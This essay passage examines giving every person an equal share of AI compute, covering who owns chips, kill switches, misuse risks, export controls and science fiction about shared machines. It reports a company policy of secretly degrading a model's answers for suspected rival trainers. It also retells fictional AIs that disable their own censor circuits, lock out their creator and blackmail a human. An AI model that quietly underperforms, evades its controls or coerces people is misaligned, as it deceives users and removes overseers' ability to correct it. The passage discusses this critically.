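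But the groups best able to pool compute are often already powerful. A company with 100,000 employees could ask them to use their compute for work, as some jobs now require a car. It would already have managers, data and a legal department to help it use that compute. Its customers might have far more compute in total, but they don't know one another and would have to agree on what to do with it.

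Political movements fall somewhere in between. If ten million supporters each gave a tenth of their share, their movement would have a million B300s, enough to run about four million agents on the earlier estimate. The agents could check every line of a government's budget or write to every voter individually. A committed minority might therefore achieve more than a majority whose members kept their compute. Somebody would have to direct the agents, which would give the movement's leader the same kind of control as the manager of a pooled fund.

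Equal shares per person would favour countries with large populations. Today, that would give the people of India and the people of China about 17% of the world's compute each. Americans would hold about 4%, a small fraction of what the United States has now, and Uruguayans about 0.04%. If a government could direct its citizens' compute in a cyberattack, their combined share would matter far more to it than any individual's. Against such an attack, Uruguay could defend itself only with allies or with something other than compute.

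## Whether governments and companies would let people keep their shares

If Lucía's share of the world's compute were in a data centre in Texas, the company that ran the building could switch it off without her consent, and the American government could order the company to do so.

### Who controls the machines

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*), most of it in chips of its own design. The United States acquired 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data.

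Even the best-known AI developers often depend on machines they don't own. The table shows how much compute each developer used in December 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and who owned it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
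| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

These five labs used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 31% of all that chip companies had sold. A government with power over every data centre could therefore have set aside 40% of the world's compute for equal shares without taking any from the leading labs, though other cloud customers and advertising systems would have had less. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may capture a much larger part of the total within a few years. If they reached 70%, setting aside 40% would require taking chips from them.

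Anthropic, the cloud company that hosts the model, and the American government could each end an allowance of Fable tokens. If each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the allowance has a 94% chance of surviving one year but only a 30% chance of surviving twenty.

Ellen Goodman objects to Zuckerberg's manifesto partly because of this dependence. She points out that he treats government as the only serious threat to freedom and asks people to trust companies to allocate compute well. Goodman prefers the approach of Ithiel de Sola Pool, who argued in *Technologies of Freedom* (1984) that people may be free to use a network as they like only if the law regulates whoever owns the wires. A cloud company with a duty to serve everyone alike, known as common carriage, couldn't drop Lucía for competing with one of its bigger clients.

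A legal duty on companies would protect a person from them but not from the government that enforces it. It would also need a legislature willing to impose it, and Goodman says Meta has helped make sure that Congress passes no binding rules.

### A chip at home

If Lucía kept her chip at home, she wouldn't need a cloud company, but her costs would be high. Besides the $43,000 chip, she would need a server and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million average American homes. A B300 running constantly at 1,400 watts would therefore use slightly more electricity than one of those homes. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $1,800 a year.

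Lucía would also get less work out of her chip than a data centre would. Suppose the chip takes 25 milliseconds to read a model from memory and has to do this for every token. It could then write 40 tokens a second in a single conversation. A data centre that used each reading to serve 50 people could produce up to 2,000 tokens a second with the same chip, although the extra arithmetic would slow it down. Lucía could raise her total to about 160 by running four agents at once, but her chip would still sit idle whenever she had no work for it. A data centre could sell those hours to someone in another time zone.

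| How Lucía holds her share | What she can run | Who could stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a developer | That developer's models | The developer, its cloud company or their governments |
| Her own chip in a data centre | Open models, including large ones if she pools chips | The operator or the local government |
| A chip at home | Smaller open models | Police at her door, the power company or a manufacturer with a remote lock |

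Chips kept in people's homes would take much longer to confiscate than shares of a data centre, whose operator could cut off millions of people in an afternoon. Uruguay has about 3.4 million people, so a police force that collected 1,000 chips a day would need more than nine years to take one from each person.

But instead of sending the police, a government could ban the sale of replacement chips and wait. In GPU World the old chips would still run the best models until they broke, but elsewhere they would fall behind long before then.

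### What people could threaten to withhold

The law could protect any of these arrangements, but only if somebody wants to uphold it. A common worry about advanced AI is that governments will stop caring what most people want once they no longer need those people's work.

Trammell and Ho trace this argument to the Industrial Revolution. Industry made it worthwhile to teach workers to read and brought them together in cities, which made it easier for them to strike if they had no political representation. This may partly explain why democracy and the welfare state spread. If robots did all the work, people would have no labour to withhold.

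Suppose a country's compute allowance costs 2% of national output. The government cancels it, and a third of all workers strike until they get it back. Workers produce about two thirds of output today, so the strike costs around 22% of output for as long as it lasts, and the government would have to give in quickly. If AI did most of the work and human labour produced only a tenth of output, the strike would cost 3.3%, which is still more than the allowance. If labour produced less than 6% of output, the strike would cost less than the allowance, and the government could let it continue forever.

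The calculation understates the power of some workers. A strike by a few thousand electricians or dockers can do far more damage than the loss of their own output. Governments also rely on soldiers, police officers and tax officials, who may refuse to take away something their own families depend on. But if AI did those jobs as well, a leader would need the cooperation of very few people.

Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people who can't threaten to strike. They compare the system that pays for this to an agreement among taxpayers, which doesn't require the people who receive the money to be able to punish anyone. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes pay for the courts that pursue him, and the others keep paying partly because the same courts would pursue them if they stopped.

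People with severe lifelong disabilities are better evidence for this than pensioners, since many have never had a job and rich countries support them anyway. Most pensioners used to work, they vote in large numbers, and nearly every taxpayer expects to become one.

However, these countries mainly support their own residents and spend well under 1% of national income on foreign aid. A worldwide compute scheme would require American voters to keep giving compute to Lucía, who will never vote in US elections or pay US taxes. National schemes are therefore much more likely to last than a global one.

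Trammell and Ho also admit that an agreement among the wealthy could break down after a shock or a renegotiation. If such agreements were perfectly reliable, nobody would need a policy, because the owners of robots could agree to make a gift to everyone else each year. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on such an agreement.

### When owners lose control

Owning the machines might make people safer than receiving an allowance, but Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that it would keep them in control for long. He compares humans who live off AI's work to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and industry needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to stay in power. Within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force, even in countries that had no political revolution.

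One reason was that factories, railways and mines replaced land as the most valuable kind of capital. Landowners could have invested in these, but most of the growth came from new firms. Outsiders found these firms hard to judge, and the founders often needed only a small loan before they could use their profits to expand.

Small losses to newcomers add up. In his simple model, if newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share of the economy in each economic generation, the owners keep 90% of it after ten generations. If newcomers take half each time, the owners keep 0.1%. He thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of the value from new growth.

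Owners also tend to know much less about a company than its managers do, as members of the Czech voucher funds discovered. Millidge expects this problem to become severe when AI systems run companies, because the systems will work faster and understand more than the human shareholders. People could lose practical control while still legally owning everything.

He doesn't expect humans to be poor. They might live much better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero. He thinks their political power would probably outlast their economic power.

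Handing out chips once may not be enough. Someone who received a B300 in 2040 could, like a landowner of 1750, end up with a fair share of an asset that no longer matters most. A right to a fixed fraction of each year's new compute would prevent dilution, but it would help little if something else, such as robots, became scarcer than compute. In GPU World, AI never becomes superhuman, so the newcomers who overtook the original owners would probably be other people rather than AIs.

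### Kill switches

Trammell and Ho describe a form of ownership that would give people something like the power to strike even if nobody needed their labour. In their thought experiment, each citizen would legally own some valuable equipment or structures, fitted with a device that let the owner quickly direct, shut down or destroy them. They admit this might sound cartoonish, but use it to show how far tangible control over capital could go.

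Suppose citizens hold switches for 40% of a country's chips, and compute produces half of national output. The government cancels a benefit that costs 2% of output, and a quarter of the citizens switch off their chips in protest. That stops a tenth of all compute and cuts output by roughly 5%. The protesters lose only the income from their own chips, much as strikers lose their wages, and the government has a strong reason to negotiate.

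Trammell and Ho warn of "immense risks" if anyone did this badly with critical infrastructure. A hacker who stole ten million keys could shut down hospitals and power grids. A foreign government could buy keys from people who needed money, and a committed minority could blackmail everyone else. If the switches destroyed the chips, a protest meant to last a week could do years of damage.

Switches would be much safer if they were reversible and took effect only after a day's notice. Hospitals could move their work to other machines, and engineers would have time to discover a theft. But a hostile government could also use the delay to send technicians to bypass the switches.

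One protection against seizure would be chips that stopped working unless their owners approved another week of operation. A government that seized the building would have useless hardware once the approvals ran out. However, some owners would forget to approve, lose their keys or die, so a large part of the country's compute might shut down by accident. A government willing to threaten owners could also make them approve whatever it wanted.

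The idea is least convincing about who would install the switches. Trammell and Ho suggest that a state could install them more cheaply than millions of small shareholders could, but the state would be limiting its own power. Citizens would probably have to demand the switches while the state still needed their work.

### The danger of giving everyone a powerful model

Some people would want to restrict equal shares to prevent mass murder, which is a much better reason than greed. If eight billion people can all direct a powerful model, a few will use it to try to kill as many others as possible.

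In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two rarely occur together. Someone who could make and release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to do it but doesn't know how. He fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would guide the loner through every step.

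There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly two decades while sending bombs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin gas and killed 14 people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of Amodei's examples involved a contagious disease, which he says was beyond even these attackers.

Access matters so much because AI could give people who want to do great harm the skill to do it. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 820 people worldwide, would release a deadly virus if they could. If only one in 10,000 of them has the skill, there is about an 8% chance that anyone is both willing and able to do it. If AI gives the skill to one in ten of them, about 82 people would be both willing and able.

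Smaller shares would hardly reduce this danger. Maria's agent could work through her whole eviction case for less than $50, and a would-be poisoner might not need many more tokens than she would. The danger comes from what the model will explain, so it is almost as great with a $20 subscription as with a full B300.

Hacking is different because attackers can use large amounts of compute. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attacked the Firefox browser in an isolated test environment. It worked out how to exploit security flaws by studying fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. It broke into six recent versions without human input, for about $1,000 each. Altman's billion tokens, worth $10,000 at Kimi's current price, would pay for ten such attacks.

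Anthropic dealt with these dangers by releasing one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The stated fear was that unrestricted access could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop bioweapons (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic worked with the US government to give Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It kept this division when it upgraded both models in September (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

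Most people would barely notice these limits. Ernesto's questions about football and his prescriptions would rarely trigger them, but Lucía's work could trigger them all the time. If Fable passed 30% of her requests to the weaker model, she would have the same number of tokens as Ernesto but would get the best model for only 70% of her requests. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives. She could apply for access to Mythos, but that programme is built around large American partners and would be unlikely to accept a freelancer in Montevideo.

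Fable also reroutes some requests that could help someone train a competing model on its answers. This protects Anthropic's business at least as much as it protects the public, and it shows how a company that restricts access for safety can use the same system for other purposes.

### The case for wider access

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but thinks people have been too quick to conclude that a few companies should control access. He warns of a "permissioned frontier" where scientists can do leading research only if one of those companies lets them.

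Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a rival AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's belief that it was entitled to decide. Holders of an equal share would face the same problem. Lucía would notice if her tokens ran out early, but she might blame herself if the model's answers quietly got worse.

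He also argues that wide access makes AI safer. Medicine and aviation improved because many talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he thinks dangerous AI needs more outside researchers for the same reason. This works well for errors people can survive and correct. Engineers made flying safer partly by studying crashes, but it would be too dangerous to rely on engineered pandemics to learn how to prevent them.

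Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute and access to leading models, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. That would help scientists much more than it would help Ernesto. His argument is a good one against leaving the frontier to a handful of companies, but a weak one for giving every person the same access to every capability.

Supporters of equal shares can also reply that defenders get AI too, and far outnumber attackers. If one person in a thousand used their compute to attack software and one in a hundred used theirs to defend it, the defenders would have ten times as much compute. Defenders can share their work, so one programmer who fixes a security hole in Firefox can protect all of its 200 million users.

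But the attacks on Firefox exploited the time before users received a fix. More compute for defenders doesn't help someone who hasn't updated their browser, and some devices, such as old routers, may never get an update. Equal compute could still favour defenders in the long run if companies learned to distribute fixes much faster.

Biology looks worse for defenders. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and get them to everyone, while the virus spread on its own. Amodei worries most about biology partly because biological attacks are so hard to defend against.

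A reasonable compromise would be to give everyone equal compute but restrict a small number of dangerous abilities. A public body would decide who gets access to those abilities and hear appeals. Lucía could then use the stronger model by proving that she tests websites for a living. This would work for closed models in data centres, but not for open models on people's own chips. If AI progress stopped, as in GPU World, open models would soon catch up, and the authorities would have to rely on defence or control the chips.

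### Export controls

A government that trusted its own citizens with equal shares might still deny them to citizens of a rival country. American export rules already bar companies from selling the best AI chips to China without a licence, so sending a B300 to every person on Earth would break the law.

NVIDIA and AMD designed weaker chips to comply with earlier versions of the rules. This helps explain why China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its computing power, as 何 reports. An equal split would give China 17% of the computing power. The United States would have to give up about 94% of its compute, falling from 72% of the world total to 4%, and roughly a tenth of what it gave up would go to China, which it regards as a military rival. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to this.

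Smuggling weakens the controls but falls far short of equalising access. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers smuggling a possible explanation for the gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Even if these were all B300s, there would be only about one for every 1,300 people there.

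An issuer could try to avoid the problem by keeping the chips in Texas and giving tokens to people abroad. But a government can also control remote use, and the United States now requires licences for some data centres that supply Chinese companies. A worldwide scheme would therefore need either a treaty between governments that currently see compute as a military advantage, or chips so abundant that governments no longer restricted them.

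### What would make a share hard to take away

A share would be much safer if no single organisation could cancel it. Suppose Lucía splits hers between three operators in three countries, and each again has a 2% chance of cutting her off in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three cut her off in the same year is eight in a million. If she needed all three at once, her chance of losing access would be about 6%. In practice the operators wouldn't be fully independent, because American companies own most of the data centres and American rules cover most of the chips. Her protection would improve if other countries built their own data centres and chips.

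The security of people's shares also depends on their legal form. Alaska's governor could cut the dividend with a veto because the money for it had to be approved in the yearly budget, alongside other spending. If people owned their compute as property and the constitution required full compensation for taking it, a government would gain little by confiscating it. This protection would work only where courts were independent enough to make the government pay.

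People would also be more likely to keep their shares if those who run the country depended on the same scheme. A judge whose daughter used her share for schoolwork, or a general whose parents relied on theirs for medical advice, would have a personal reason to defend it. Fewer powerful people would defend a programme only for the poor.

Governments will insist on some way to cut off compute to a person who is planning an attack, and they could use the same power against their opponents. A law could require a separate court order for each person, with a time limit and a right of appeal. If Uruguay's judges approved 1,000 orders a day, cutting off the whole country would take more than nine years, as long as it would take to collect chips from people's homes. Data centre operators would have to build their systems so that nobody could be cut off without a court order, and voters would have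 to insist on this while politicians still needed their work and their votes.

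## Fiction about powerful machines that everyone can use

Since the 1940s, novelists have imagined how people would live if everyone could use a powerful machine. Fiction can show how a rule for sharing such machines might affect someone's marriage or job, but not how likely those effects are, because the author decides what happens. The Computer History Museum admires the oldest story discussed here for its foresight, but notes that few such writers were trying to make predictions. They mostly wrote about lasting themes, such as people's dependence on their tools and their fear of losing control of them.

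In *Computing Utopia*, Stainforth and Walton (2019) study novels about "computational economies", societies in which computers largely determine who gets which resources. They warn critics against reducing these books to advice about the future or a diagnosis of the present. Readers can still ask who gets what in each invented society and what keeps the arrangement going.

### One machine that answers everyone

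In Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), every home has a "logic", a machine with a screen and keyboard. People use their logics to make calls, check the weather, do sums and get their children's homework done. Each logic connects to "the tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts. Nobody rations the answers, and the only limit is a set of censor circuits that reject some questions with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service."

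A fault too small for the factory's gauges to detect gives one logic, Joe, a mind of its own. Joe isn't malicious and only wants to do its job well. From a family's flat, it rearranges the tank, switches off the censor circuits and makes every logic in town offer to help people do anything they don't know how to do.

Some of the results are excellent. A drunk learns how to sober up in minutes and gets rich selling the recipe. A logic gives a researcher the solution to a problem his laboratory has worked on for thirty years. But a fourteen-year-old who asks for a way to make money fast gets plans for a counterfeiting machine, and spends 2,000 credits before anyone catches him. A repairman who asks as a joke how to get rid of his wife gets a recipe for an undetectable poison. There are 54 more robberies than usual in a day, and a group who think they are superior to everyone else start asking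 about weapons.

Amodei's fear of "a genius in everyone's pocket" is the same as Leinster's, eighty years later. Most of Leinster's users want nothing more harmful than gossip about their neighbours, yet civilisation nearly collapses within two days. The narrator blames "too many answers being given to too many questions".

He begs the technicians to shut the tank down. One of them replies that it has done the computing for every business for years, carries 94% of television programmes and records every commercial agreement, so people no longer know how to live without it. Instead, the technicians try to block dangerous subjects one at a time. They block explosives first, but by then other users have found out how to move money between banks.

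In the end the narrator uses the open system to find the one machine capable of all this. He asks a coin-operated logic, which gives him the address because logics can't lie. He then closes the system by replacing Joe with an ordinary logic and hiding Joe in his cellar.

That leaves only one man able to use the most powerful machine in the world. He is already tempted to switch Joe on when he gets old, just long enough to ask how to stay young, though he thinks the answer "couldn't be allowed out general, of course". Leinster treats this as comedy, but it is close to what Konwinski objects to in AI companies, where somebody restricts a dangerous machine for good reasons and then finds that he would like to use it himself.

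In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994, Roger Williams builds the safeguards into the machine itself. Lawrence, a computer scientist, gives his computers Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The computers must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless that would cause harm, and must otherwise protect themselves. A reporter asks one of Lawrence's early machines whether all humans are equal under these laws. The machine must protect everyone equally, so if Lawrence and a murderer were both drowning and the murderer was closer to shore, it would save the murderer, because it would be more likely to succeed. It doesn't obey everyone equally, since it puts its owner's orders before the reporter's.

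Lawrence's most advanced computer, Prime Intellect, discovers how to control matter directly. It uses this power to save Caroline, a 106-year-old woman dying in a nearby hospital, and then enlarges itself so it can treat her properly. Once it understands that everyone ages, the First Law requires it to intervene, so it makes everyone immortal. It also gives people whatever they ask for.

While Prime Intellect is still exploring its new power, Lawrence tries to add three rules. It accepts bans on altering people without their permission and on reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a ban on changing their surroundings, because that would stop it from saving lives. Soon it locks him out altogether. Nearly 600 years later, he can watch how it reaches its decisions but can't change them.

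Under Williams's decision rule, the machine divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting for each law, and it must act if the result is below one. Caroline, young again and bored, takes up a sport in which people die violently and Prime Intellect then revives them. She signs contracts to stop it from rescuing her too early. When she changes her mind halfway through, the number for obeying her falls to about 1.06. Her way of life depends on this number, which nobody can vote on, and the sport might never have existed if the machine had disapproved of it slightly more.

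Even in this world, Lawrence may do things that others can't, and Caroline gets more of the machine's attention because she was its first patient. Animals and aliens get nothing, because Lawrence's definition of "human" left them out. So when Prime Intellect found life on hundreds of other worlds, it saw a possible threat to humans and shut that life down. A scheme for equal shares would also need a definition of a person, and whoever wrote it would decide who was left out.

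In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence worries that a number close to one could trap the machine in an endless loop, with each decision undoing the last. Near the end of the novel, he and Caroline wake up on what appears to be the real Earth, probably mortal again. In the essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams suggests that either they overloaded the machine and it broke, or it had worked out that giving people what they asked for didn't make them happy and was trying something else.

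He thinks people enjoy accomplishing things more than having them. He had known professional card counters who were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour, because they had mastered the game. A few gamblers are weak evidence about people in general, but Altman has a similar worry about people who only receive a dividend from AI. The problem would be much smaller in GPU World, where people would still have plenty to accomplish.

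### The same allowance for everyone

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), scarcity hasn't quite disappeared, so people need a rule for sharing. The story begins in an America where robots have taken most jobs and the robots' owners have kept the proceeds. The unemployed live in guarded housing blocks that they can't leave. Jake, the narrator, gets out because his father bought him two shares in 4GC, a company that runs a new society in Australia.

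Every citizen there receives 1,000 credits a week to spend on anything the robots make. Prices reflect only the resources used. A home costs between 100 and 500 credits a week, and Cynthia, one of Jake's guides, spends about 70 on clothes because she likes a new outfit every day. Many people don't use up their credits.

The allowance is a flow share, and other rules keep people from building a fortune out of it. Nobody owns anything permanently, and whatever people have used is recycled when they die, so there is nothing to inherit. The robots make no profit, so savers have no companies to invest in. These rules would prevent the thrifty tenth in the savers' model, who ended up with most of the compute, from even starting to accumulate it.

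People can still pool their credits for large projects. In Brain's story, millions of people pay in advance for trips to a hotel in orbit, and robots then build the space elevators to reach it. If two million people gave 100 credits each, the project would have as much to spend as 200,000 people receive in a week. The society also sets aside a large block of resources for scientists and inventors, so they don't depend on such collections. The equal allowance therefore divides only what remains, as in Altman's example, where 60% of the tokens go to the market first. Brain shows nobody arguing about how much to set aside for research, though this would be one of the most important political questions in such a society.

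Brain is more interesting on how equality feels. Jake finds that envy has largely vanished because everyone knows that they all have the same allowance, though clothes designers still compete for fame and awards. His friend Burt spends nearly all his time in virtual worlds and uses hardly any resources, while Jake moves to a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows his own food and makes clay pots. The same allowance suits both, and neither minds how the other uses it.

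Admission was much less equal. The founder sold a billion shares at $1,000 each, and each share admits one person. Jake could never have bought one after losing his job. He gives his spare to Burt, who would otherwise have stayed behind. With today's population, a billion shares would leave seven people in eight without one.

The budget is also unrealistic. For about $600 per citizen, roughly a seventieth of the price of one B300, the founder buys all the land, mines and factories a billion people need to support themselves. The story assumes that the robots make everything else free, which isn't evidence that this could happen.

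The society uses implants to keep order. Brain describes a computer that replaces three neck bones and routes every nerve signal through itself. It lets people make calls, order goods and watch films by thinking, and it records everything they see, hear and do. Robot referees monitor the recordings. If someone is about to hit another person with a bat, a referee cuts the connection between the attacker's brain and muscles and takes over the body. Everyone helps make the rules, and there hasn't been a murder for years.

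Linda, Jake's other guide, assures him that the system is nothing like Manna, the program that ordered American workers around, because the user is always in control, but that is true only until a referee disagrees. Citizens have equal credits, but each has far less power than whoever or whatever directs the referees. Jake asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and creating an army of zombies. Linda answers that the system learns and makes moral judgements instead of blindly running programs. Today's language models also learn, but attackers still trick them into doing things they shouldn't.

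Nothing goes wrong in Brain's Australia, but a society in which one system could take control of a billion people's bodies needs much better protection than he gives it. His book is better read as a picture of what people might do with an equal allowance than as a guide to making one last.

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) applies the rule to computing power itself. Its citizens are software minds who live in communities called polises. Their rights differ between polises but always include an inalienable, proportional share of the polis's processing power. This share matters more to them than it would to Lucía, because a software mind stops thinking without compute.

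Early in the book, a polis creates a mind that has no parents and becomes a citizen once it is self-aware. Each new citizen shrinks the others' shares, as copied people would in any equal-shares scheme, so the right to a share protects citizens only as long as somebody limits the number of new minds or keeps building computers.

### Computers that work out what people need

In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), anarchists on the moon Anarres have built a society without government, law, property or money, so nobody receives an allowance. Stainforth and Walton point out that computers coordinate the work and distribute the goods, a detail readers easily miss. A central office called Divlab tracks every job, vacancy and worker, and a clerk can find a match within five minutes.

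Divlab can't force anyone to take a job. In principle, a person could live anywhere, do nothing and eat in the common dining halls. People work out of solidarity and fear of what the neighbours will think. The pressure can be harsh on people like Tirin, a playwright whose work has caused controversy. He is qualified to teach mathematics, but Divlab sends him to mend roads in a remote settlement. When he protests that there has been a mistake, the computers repeat the posting, and he goes.

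No law compelled Tirin, so he has no law to appeal to. He can appeal only to the opinion of people who may already dislike his plays. A person whose compute allowance stopped could at least go to court over a contract or a statute.

The settlers of Anarres knew that putting the computers in one town would permanently threaten their freedom, and relied on constant vigilance to contain the threat. Stainforth and Walton think Le Guin worries too much about this choice between central and local control. Companies that run online platforms have since shaped what millions of people do without giving orders, by designing the rules under which users deal with one another. The issuer of a universal token could do the same by choosing which models people could use it for.

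In Matthew De Abaitua's *If Then* (2015), a computer system called the Process runs the town of Lewes after the British state collapses. It monitors people's bodies and experiences to work out what they need, then makes and distributes it. If a woman's dress is uncomfortable, her implant registers her irritation and her next dress fits better. The Process could match every repairman with a customer automatically, but it leaves time for a street market because people are happier with one.

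The Process's overriding aim is fairness, which it measures in more than 120 ways. In some respects this improves on equal shares. If everyone got a billion tokens, Ernesto would get nothing extra for needing a hearing aid that Lucía doesn't need, whereas the Process would take his need into account. But to give people what they need, it has to watch them constantly, while an equal-shares scheme would only have to check that each applicant is a real person who hasn't already signed up.

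Equal shares are also much easier to check. Lucía could compare her allowance with a neighbour's and see at once if something was wrong, but nobody in Lewes can tell whether a combination of 120 measurements is fair. This becomes frightening when the Process starts to recreate a First World War battle, with townspeople as soldiers and real bloodshed. One of its defenders says the Process has calculated that the battle will prevent a greater disaster. He is probably wrong, but the townspeople have no way to check his claim.

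Stainforth and Walton also discuss two novels based on real attempts to run an economy by computer, which show why fiction is poor evidence of what such systems would do. One is Jorge Baradit's *Synco* (2008), based on Project Cybersyn, which Chile's socialist government began in 1971. The project had one central computer and a network of telex machines, and its designers hoped to coordinate nationalised factories while leaving workers a good deal of independence. A military coup ended it before they could finish. In the novel, the coup fails, Chile completes the system and it becomes an instrument of total surveillance. Baradit assumes that outcome, since the real project was far too small and short-lived to show whether it would have become oppressive. Le Guin's anarchists are no better as evidence that planning by computer would work.

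Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty* (2010) mixes invented scenes with the history of the Soviet scientists who hoped in the 1960s that computers would make a planned economy rich. They designed models for supply, transport and production, but the state never put their systems into practice. Their machines were too weak to plan everything centrally, and political support faded after Khrushchev lost power. Readers learn more from this history about how a scheme might fail than from most invented disasters, though it is only one case.

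### Thinking time for sale

In Egan's earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), computing power is a commodity. People who can afford it have their brains scanned and live on as software, called Copies. Even the fastest Copies think about seventeen times more slowly than people with bodies. The richest Copies own their computers and have trust funds to maintain them, while poorer Copies buy processing time on a world market.

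In Egan's story, a Copy who runs out of money slows down instead of starving. At the top speed, a year in the outside world feels like about three weeks. To a Copy who could pay for only a tenth as much computing, the same year would feel like about two days. Their own thoughts would seem normal, but friends and children outside would seem to age very quickly. Poorer Copies may lose touch even with richer ones, so some of them meet in clubs where everybody agrees to run at the speed of the slowest person present for the length of the visit.

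The market works well enough until somebody wants a great deal of computing at once. When a project to control the weather begins buying processing power on a huge scale, it prices out other users, including the Copies, who are people that need computing power to keep running. The Copies can't dismiss the project as frivolous, because it might save thousands of lives.

Very rich Copies can afford high prices, but they fear that governments might one day turn their computers off. A man named Paul Durham offers them places in a simulated city that, according to his strange theory of physics, will keep running without any hardware. Two poorer Copies stow away in the city's software.

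Of these novels, *Permutation City* comes closest to the conditions of GPU World. Extra compute lets the Copies think faster but doesn't make them more intelligent, much as a person with more B300s could run more agents on the same model. Even so, those who can pay for the most computing experience time at a different rate from everyone else.

### Free blankets and an expensive book

Neal Stephenson, a judge of the GPU World contest, imagined a mixture of free provision and markets in *The Diamond Age* (1995). Machines called matter compilers assemble objects from individual atoms. Anyone can get simple food, water or a blanket for free from a public compiler. Better goods cost money, and the rich show their status by buying handmade ones.

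The compilers depend on the Feed, a network of pipes that delivers raw materials from plants belonging to a few powerful groups. A poor family can't starve as long as the Feed is running, but it has no say in who owns the pipes. Chinese rebels attack the pipes during an uprising. Some characters hope to replace the Feed with a technology called the Seed, which would let people make things without a central supplier, but opponents fear that the Seed would also let anyone make weapons. Both sides have a point, and similar concerns arise over whether people should hold compute in a data centre or at home.

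The novel's most valuable object is an interactive book, *A Young Lady's Illustrated Primer*, which teaches its reader through stories that adapt to her life. An engineer designs it for a lord's granddaughter and secretly makes a copy for his own daughter. Thieves rob him on the way home, and the copy ends up with Nell, a neglected four-year-old whose mother has a series of violent boyfriends. The Primer teaches her to read, to fight and eventually to lead.

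So far the story makes a strong case for universal access. Nell has only free blankets and a bad home, and a superb tutor makes her the equal of anyone. But the Primer can't yet produce a convincing human voice, so actors hired over the network read its lines. One of them, Miranda, reads most of the lines Nell hears, guesses that the child is in danger, and devotes years to her. The lord's granddaughter hears many different actors and never forms such a bond. Later, hundreds of thousands of abandoned Chinese girls get versions with computer-generated voices. They grow up disciplined and capable, but they become an army led by Nell.

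Stephenson may be wrong about how much a human voice matters, and by 2026 a computer could easily have read the lines. But his point about unequal help still applies. If every child in the world had the same AI tutor, only some would also have an adult who noticed when they were frightened.

### Machines that owe people nothing

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, the first of which appeared in 1987, describe perhaps the most attractive society of all. The Culture has no money and hardly any laws. People live for centuries in good health and can have almost any object or experience they ask for. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live.

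In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people don't need a share of compute because the Minds, the AIs that run their society, can do whatever a person might have used it for. Nobody controls a Mind. Humans vote on some questions, including whether to go to war, but they couldn't run a ship or a world without the machines. Refusing to work would give them no leverage, because the machines don't need their labour.

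In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's secret service wants a brilliant game player named Gurgeh to visit a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a game. He is reluctant to leave his comfortable home for years. A small robot helps him cheat in a match and then blackmails him into going, so he never freely chooses to leave. The mission brings down the empire, and Gurgeh returns home. At the end, readers learn that the robot was working for the secret service.

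Prime Intellect provides for people because laws in its software require it to, while the Minds in Banks's Culture do so because they like people and find them interesting. Banks makes this believable by giving the Minds humour, vanity and a conscience, and his Culture has lasted for thousands of years. But a citizen who stopped trusting the Minds would have no independent means of support, because they supply everything she has and could stop.

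## The GPU World contest and recent scenarios of universal access

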